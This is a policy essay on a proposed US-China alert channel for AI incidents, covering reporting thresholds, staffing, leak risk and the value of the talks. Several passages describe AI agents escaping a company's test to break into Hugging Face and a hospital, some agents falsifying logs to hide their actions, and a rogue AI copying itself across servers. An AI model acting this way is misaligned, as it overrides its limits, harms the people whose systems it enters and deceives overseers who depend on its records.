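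The Chinese government has much more power over its companies. Lee and Hedlin write that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, recently ordered safety tests and protections against loss of control. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But several ministries and agencies share responsibility for AI, and many of the best technical specialists work at private institutes that cannot demand to see a company's models or internal records. Whoever runs a damaged network must report a cyber incident within hours. That rule covers the hospital in Chengdu, but it is less clear how soon a Chinese developer would have to report that its own agents had broken into a hospital in Ohio.

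Many Chinese developers also release their models' weights for anyone to download. If someone else runs one of those models and loses control of it, the developer may never find out, in which case the first step of the process fails.

### Setting the notification threshold

Once officials have a company's report, they have to decide whether it meets the notification threshold. In New York, Bessent proposed alerts for AI incidents that could threaten national security but did not explain how the system would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A duty officer would struggle to apply a standard this vague. Stephen Wu, an investment manager, asked AFP whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

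Specialists have suggested more usable tests. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, sets an even higher threshold, defining an incident as a single event in which an AI system endangers life or property and which needs an urgent, large-scale response.

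| Event | Unauthorised access by an agent | Serious physical or economic harm | Emergency needing a large-scale response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents shut down a hospital | Report | Report | Report |
| A model enters a closed part of a health statistics service but reaches no patient records | Report | Probably no report | No report |
| Agents break into a platform that developers in both countries use | Report | Depends on the damage | Depends on what they took |
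| Troops set out to seize a foreign ship because of a false AI report, and turn back | No report | No report | Probably no report |

The last row is based on a CNN story described in *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline* (Kahn, 2026). Earlier in 2026, an AI system that combined secret and public information fabricated a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. American officials discovered the mistake only after aircraft with armed personnel had taken off to intercept the ship. The mistake could have led to an armed clash, but on most readings none of the three tests would require Washington to tell Beijing about it.

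The World Health Organization's rules on epidemics suggest a better approach. Officials ask four questions about an outbreak, covering how serious it is, how unusual, and how likely it is to spread abroad or to disrupt travel and trade. If they answer yes to two, they must notify the organisation within 24 hours. For AI, officials could ask:

- Did the event harm people or disrupt an essential service?
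- Did the system do something its operators had not expected?
- Did it reach computers in the other country?
- Could the other government mistake it for an attack?

If the threshold were two yes answers, both the statistics service and the ship would qualify. Officials might still hesitate to report the ship, because it would embarrass them and Beijing might never find out.

Staff would also have to work out whether an incident was an accident. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents fall into two categories: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. Elmgren and Koh would keep clearly hostile acts by a state out of the channel. That is sensible, since no government will send an alert about its own attack. But nobody may know which kind of incident it is for the first few hours, so staff should be able to send a message before they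 know the cause. Sisson added that if an incident involved nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, word should quickly reach both leaders.

Elmgren and Koh want alerts to be voluntary, which Congress would probably accept more easily than a duty to report. But without a promise from each government to report everything above the threshold, Beijing could not take a quiet week as even weak evidence that nothing serious had happened in American laboratories.

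Officials also need the expertise to apply the threshold they choose. According to Lee and Hedlin, American developers released 59 notable AI models in 2025 and British developers released one. Yet the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, while its British equivalent has almost $90 million. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that if no agency can evaluate models and define thresholds, endorsement by the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

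### The message and the reply

Triolo thought each government would probably need dedicated technical staff, either in an existing AI safety institution or in a new regulator. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with help from the Commerce Department's testing centre. The State Department already runs the American centre that exchanges missile notices with Russia. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political crises may disrupt military contacts more easily. Neither government has said who will run its end of the channel.

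The existing lines are too slow. The agents' whole attack on Hugging Face lasted about 48 hours, and Elmgren and Koh point out that a call on the two countries' defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice.

A standard form would save time. *Incident reporting*, a proposal for a US-China system, asks for a short summary within 48 hours, covering the model, what failed, whether anyone has contained it, the effects and what happens next. The first message could leave out the model's name and how it escaped. Beijing would need to know that a company's test had caused the attack on the hospital, that no government had ordered it, whether the agents were still running, and how Chinese engineers could recognise and block their traffic. American officials might get some details wrong at first, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified logs to hide what they had done. The sender should therefore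 mark each fact as confirmed or suspected and promise to correct mistakes.

Somebody then has to receive the message. Kimmel warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that an AI line could go unused, as the defence link did during the balloon affair. An automatic receipt would help, but it would only prove that the message arrived. The Chinese end also needs an engineer who understands the message and has the authority to warn other hospitals.

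How much the warning helps depends on what has gone wrong. If OpenAI has stopped its agents, the hospital can restore its records from backups and others can fix the same weakness in their own systems. Kahn considers a worse case, in which a rogue AI attacks banks and copies itself onto servers around the world. A warning might give the other country time to protect its financial system, but it is much less clear what either government could do next without shutting down large parts of the internet.

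Beijing would also want proof that the attack was an accident. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum that would define terms, set procedures for alerts, and consult after incidents and review them. Technical officials and company representatives would take part. In the hospital's case, the two sides could compare its records of the attack with OpenAI's records of the test. If the times and targets matched, Beijing would have better evidence than an American official's word. But OpenAI would have to show a Chinese delegation some of its internal records, and some members of Congress would object.

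### More alerts mean more leaks

Several people in both governments would know about each secret alert, and any of them could leak it. An American senator who heard of one could complain that the administration had told China about a weakness in an American model. Chinese readers might ask why their government had accepted an apology from the country whose software closed a hospital. Such leaks would make officials in both countries reluctant to use the channel.

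Suppose, with an invented figure, that each alert has a 5 per cent chance of leaking and that the leaks are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of n alerts leaks is

P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

With ten alerts a year, the chance of at least one damaging story that year is about 40 per cent. With forty, it is about 87 per cent. A low alert threshold catches more dangerous events, but it also makes a damaging story very likely.

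If a government sent hardly any alerts, nobody would know whether the line worked. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month of a fault, such as an expired password or a contact who has changed jobs, a line that nobody has tried for a year has a 46 per cent chance of being faulty, and the staff would find out during an emergency.

### Four rules that would help

Routine test messages solve much of this problem, because a test contains no secret. If thirty of the forty messages in a year are tests, only the other ten could do harm if they leaked, and the chance of a damaging leak falls from 87 per cent back to 40. Staff still practise almost weekly, much as the Moscow-Washington hotline's operators practise through hourly tests. Elmgren and Koh also recommend regular non-emergency exchanges, which would give staff the practice at understanding each other that test messages alone do not.

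A fixed form reduces the number of people who handle each alert. If a letter drafted from scratch passes through twenty officials, each with a 0.25 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 5 per cent, as in the example. If the form needs only four officials, the chance falls to 1 per cent per alert, or about 10 per cent a year for ten alerts. The form also limits what a leak can reveal. But an unusual accident may not fit the boxes, so staff need a space for free text, and they will sometimes put too much in it.

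The governments could also agree on a delay before they publish anything. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it in public. A leak would matter only if it came before the agreed date. If half the risk of a leak falls in the first month and the governments publish after a month, the chance that at least one of ten alerts leaks early is about 22 per cent. But the two governments cannot stop everyone else who knows about an incident from disclosing it sooner. Hugging Face announced its own break-in within days, and patients would notice a closed hospital at once.

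The last rule, a promise that an alert is not an admission of guilt, deals with the fear that an honest report will invite punishment. This happened to South Africa in November 2021, when its scientists identified a new coronavirus variant and other countries banned flights from the region within days. The European Union already makes a version of this promise in its reporting template for the most powerful general-purpose AI models, under which a company admits no wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

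The promise would be weaker between rival states, since no court could enforce it. Beijing could accept that the alert proved nothing and still demand compensation for the hospital, and patients' families could still sue OpenAI. The promise would be most useful inside each government, where officials could cite it to a lawyer who wanted to delay the alert until the investigation was over.

By mid-November neither government had publicly accepted any of the four rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 21 September, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that Beijing had not said whether it agreed to the American proposal. Neither the announcement on 25 September nor Bessent's call in November for prompt warnings settled the staffing or the threshold. Test messages should be the easiest of the four to accept, because they reveal nothing about either country's AI and give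 legislators nothing to attack.

### What to tell the public

Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the governments protected sensitive information. They should therefore agree on what can be made public before the first real alert, while neither is angry or embarrassed.

When an event is already public, as the hospital's closure would be, silence about the alert would encourage rumours. Both governments could confirm within a day that one had warned or questioned the other, and give the date. They could withhold the technical details and any judgement about blame until the joint review had finished. If the event is not yet public, they could wait until engineers had repaired the weakness, up to a fixed deadline. Meanwhile, each government could confidentially brief a few people at home, such as the senior members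 of the relevant committees in Washington.

They could also publish the number of alerts and tests once a year without describing any of them. Legislators would then know the line was in use, and a leaked alert would attract less attention if everyone already knew there had been, say, nine others.

The two governments could agree in advance on a statement to use if word of the channel's use leaked, such as "The channel was used, and both sides followed its rules," so that neither would have to improvise in public. In the hospital case, Beijing would still face pressure to call the event an American attack, and Washington would want to call it a company's mistake. If both had agreed to say nothing about the cause for two weeks, their engineers would have time to compare the records before either government assigned blame.

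## Whether the talks are worth protecting

Writing rules for an incident channel takes months of officials' time. A government may also have to defend the talks during a scandal or hold back a sanction to keep them going. Some people who know Beijing well doubt that the talks are worth it.

Critics of the talks argue that China benefits from them even if it never agrees to anything. While the two sides are meeting, they say, Washington hesitates to add export controls, and Chinese delegates learn what worries American developers. Each round produces a statement and a date for the next, which both governments present as progress. Washington then softens other policies to keep the dialogue going. If China makes a promise about its software, Americans can't inspect Chinese computers to check whether it has kept the promise.

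Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that Xi uses his relationship with Trump to "forestall future competitive actions" (*A grand display for Xi reveals the limits of Trump's summitry* (2026)). After Shenzhen, the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen said Xi had got what he wanted, which was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking" (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026)). Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that an AI channel would probably involve theft of intellectual property. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reported that top American officials doubted anyone could enforce or verify an agreement.

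The talks have sceptics in China too. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology (The Korea Times, *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, 2026). Trump voiced the same suspicion about China on the last day of Xi's visit, telling reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress" (CBS News). Each government may well hope to slow the other down, but there is little sign that the talks have slowed either country's progress.

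### What happened in Geneva

The sceptics' best evidence from talks on AI is the US-China meeting of May 2024. An American official said beforehand that the two sides would discuss how each defined "risk" and "safety" (Han, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*, 2024). Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Seth Center, who led the State Department's team, called the Chinese delegates professional and courteous but said they had "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" (WVIA, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, 2026).

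No Chinese participant has published a comparable account, so this is mostly the American version. The Chinese delegates may also have meant what they said. Jake Sullivan thought Beijing found talk of losing control of AI abstract because it cared more about using AI in industry than about building the most powerful systems. The delegates also had reason to complain about export controls. RSIS (2024), a Singapore research institute, noted that Washington was considering extending them from chips to AI software around the time of the meeting.

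*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) blames a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. That is only partly right, because the Chinese readout, translated by Geopolitechs (2024), also lists officials who regulate AI. The paper also describes the meeting as focused on military AI, but neither government's readout mentions military AI.

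Center himself thinks some things have changed. He told his interviewer that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that having several capable models has made China more confident. In July 2026 Xi named loss of control as a risk in a prominent speech. In September China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The research group Concordia AI found that monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. But it found that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year.

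Daniel Remler, another American who was in Geneva, accepts that the party would hate an AI it couldn't control, but he considers it "a huge leap" from there to wanting a negotiated solution, especially while China believes it is behind. One reason to hold the next rounds is that they could show whether he is right.

### Has Washington gone soft to keep talking?

AI talks have not stopped new US export controls, if China hoped they would. On 2 December 2024, just over two weeks after Biden and Xi agreed on their statement about nuclear weapons, the United States restricted more chips and chip-making tools. The rule on renting computing power took effect the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

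The sceptics have better evidence from outside the AI talks. In May 2023 Reuters reported that the State Department had held back export controls and human rights sanctions after the balloon affair to limit the damage to relations. In November 2025, as part of the trade truce reached in Busan, Washington suspended for a year a rule that had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China's hold over rare earths explains that concession better than any wish to keep a dialogue. Even so, American officials sometimes delay a measure because a meeting is coming, and they rarely announce the delay.

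Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants tighter chip controls and also supports the talks. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he would limit the talks to safety and exclude export controls. That would remove much of the temptation to trade one for the other, but the separation is difficult to arrange while Bessent and He Lifeng negotiate both.

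Jeannette Chu, once the senior American export control attaché in Beijing, uses the sceptics' point about spying to argue for the talks. She sees them as the way Washington gets "visibility into where China is going", Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Without them, she said, Americans would be less able to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument may persuade a senator, but it also confirms the suspicion of Yuyuan Tantian's readers that Washington uses the talks to look for Chinese weaknesses.

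### Eight rounds with little to show?

The objection that meetings replace results is based largely on the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, which the United States and China held every year from 2009 to 2016. The US secretaries of state and the treasury met their Chinese counterparts, and scores of other officials attended. By the end, each round produced a list of more than 100 outcomes.

American trade officials under Robert Lighthizer, Trump's first trade representative, told Congress that such dialogues had largely failed to change China's economic policy. The record on investment supports that view. At the 2013 round, China agreed to negotiate an investment treaty covering every sector it did not specifically exclude, but the treaty was still unfinished when Obama left office. The first Trump administration then replaced the dialogue with four smaller ones. The economic one met only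 once, in July 2017, and issued no joint statement.

The climate talks went better. In April 2013 the two governments set up a climate working group, which reported to the annual dialogue. In November 2014 Obama and Xi announced their national emissions targets together, which made the Paris agreement of 2015 easier to reach. Specialists who met between the annual sessions had prepared the bargain that the presidents finally made.

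Climate officials wanted something each country could do for its own reasons, whereas American trade officials wanted China to change how it ran its economy. Preventing AI accidents looks more like the climate case. The complaint about long lists still applies, though, because a promise to hold a workshop and a cut in emissions each count as one outcome on a list of 100.

### What FireEye counted

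The 2015 accord against commercial hacking is the closest precedent for a promise about software, because an outside company, the American security firm FireEye, measured what happened. FireEye investigated break-ins for its customers, and its *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 groups it suspected of being based in China or working for it. From early 2013 to mid-2016, those groups broke into 262 networks, 182 of them American. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that activity fell from more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

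But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their promise. FireEye attributed it to several causes:

- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private ends.
- Security companies had exposed the hackers in public.
- Washington had charged five Chinese officers in May 2014 and later threatened sanctions.

Activity dropped again shortly before Xi's visit in September 2015, a drop FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged to avoid bad publicity. The accord can therefore explain only part of the improvement, and perhaps not a large part.

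The count also does not prove that China kept its word. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In several cases they installed back doors or collected passwords, but FireEye did not see them take data. Some were looking at navigation software, which has military as well as commercial uses, and the accord banned only theft for commercial advantage. FireEye could see only part of the world's networks, and emptywheel (2016), a national security blog, noted that the latest figures might rise as more victims discovered old break-ins. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016) reported that a senior American official was not yet ready to declare full compliance.

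The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the accord. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with stealing companies' secrets for China's Ministry of State Security. A trade war had begun by then, so Beijing had less reason for restraint. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls the accord "short-lived and unenforceable". There seems to be no later count comparable to FireEye's, so it is hard to say how much of the hacking came back.

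The result only partly supports sceptics who say that nobody can check a promise about software. FireEye measured the break-ins without Beijing's help, because intruders leave traces on their victims' machines. AI agents that break into a foreign hospital would leave traces too. But measuring the break-ins was not enough to make China comply, and nobody outside a laboratory could measure what a model does inside it.

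### Human control without inspectors

The understanding on military decisions is even harder to check, and neither government has published a way to do so. The Straits Times reported that Bessent insisted the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but competition is the most likely reason for breaking it.

A fleet of armed drones that choose their own targets looks the same to a satellite or an inspector on the runway as a fleet in which an officer takes 20 seconds to approve each target. The autonomous fleet may fire first, so a commander who suspects his rival of removing the officer has a strong reason to remove his own.

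Bessent could still be right if both armed forces want to keep people involved whatever the other side does. MacCarthy and Schonander read the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons this way. In their view, each government thought human control wise for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and where to say so. Such a promise needs no inspectors, but it also changes very little, since both sides would have done the same without it.

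Each government could at least publish its own rules on who must approve an attack, as the Pentagon did in 2012 and again in 2023. Nobody abroad could confirm that officers followed the rules, but an officer ordered to ignore them would know that the order broke a public rule.

### How much to expect

McGuire said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the limited results of September 2026 may already be close to the most the relationship allows, as VOA reported. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

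Experienced negotiators are nearly as cautious. Kimmel asked people who had taken part in official US-China dialogues, and others from unofficial AI safety dialogues, to rate twelve possible subjects for the talks. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about almost every subject. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable if it worked.

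Experts can also be too pessimistic about talks. An article published on 17 September quoted Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as saying a round of talks before Xi's visit now looked "entirely unlikely". Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York three days later.

On this evidence, the talks are worth officials' time, some embarrassment and a few hostile questions in Congress, but they have not yet produced anything that would justify giving up an export control on chips to keep them going.

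### Telling a working dialogue from an empty one

Outsiders judging whether a dialogue is working should look for things that an empty one would rarely produce. A meeting held on schedule is weak evidence, because the Strategic and Economic Dialogue managed that for eight years. Take an example with invented figures, in which an outsider first thinks a dialogue is equally likely to be working or empty. If nine in ten working dialogues meet on schedule and eight in ten empty ones do too, news of a meeting raises the chance that this one works from 50 to only 53 per cent. If six in ten working dialogues publish an agreed definition of an incident, but only one in ten empty ones does, news of a definition raises the chance from 50 to 86 per cent.

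| What to look at | In a working dialogue | In an empty one | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | The same specialists return each time | Ministers attend, with whoever is available | No technical staff named |
| Wording | The definition of an incident becomes more exact | Each round repeats "risks and benefits" | No definition published |
| Use of the channel | Governments report how many tests and alerts they sent | The channel exists only in announcements | No messages reported |
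| Policy at home | A government changes a rule after learning something | Each side describes what it already does | No change credited to the talks |
| Bad weeks | Specialists meet despite a new sanction or scandal | A round disappears without explanation | No sign of the round expected on 27 November |
| Other policy | Export rules come out when they are ready | Officials hold them until after the meeting | A chip rule came out three days before Shenzhen |

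Changes at home are the hardest of these to fake. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal for now was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. If American officials described how a company's AI agents had escaped, and Chinese regulators then required developers to test for the same weakness, the talks would have made both countries safer without a treaty. An outsider might see the new rule without learning that it came from the talks, so quiet talks can seem to achieve less than they do.

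Center advised the negotiators to "test, press and verify" whatever China agreed to. As a small first step, each side could promise to answer test messages within an hour for three months, and both could then publish how often they did.
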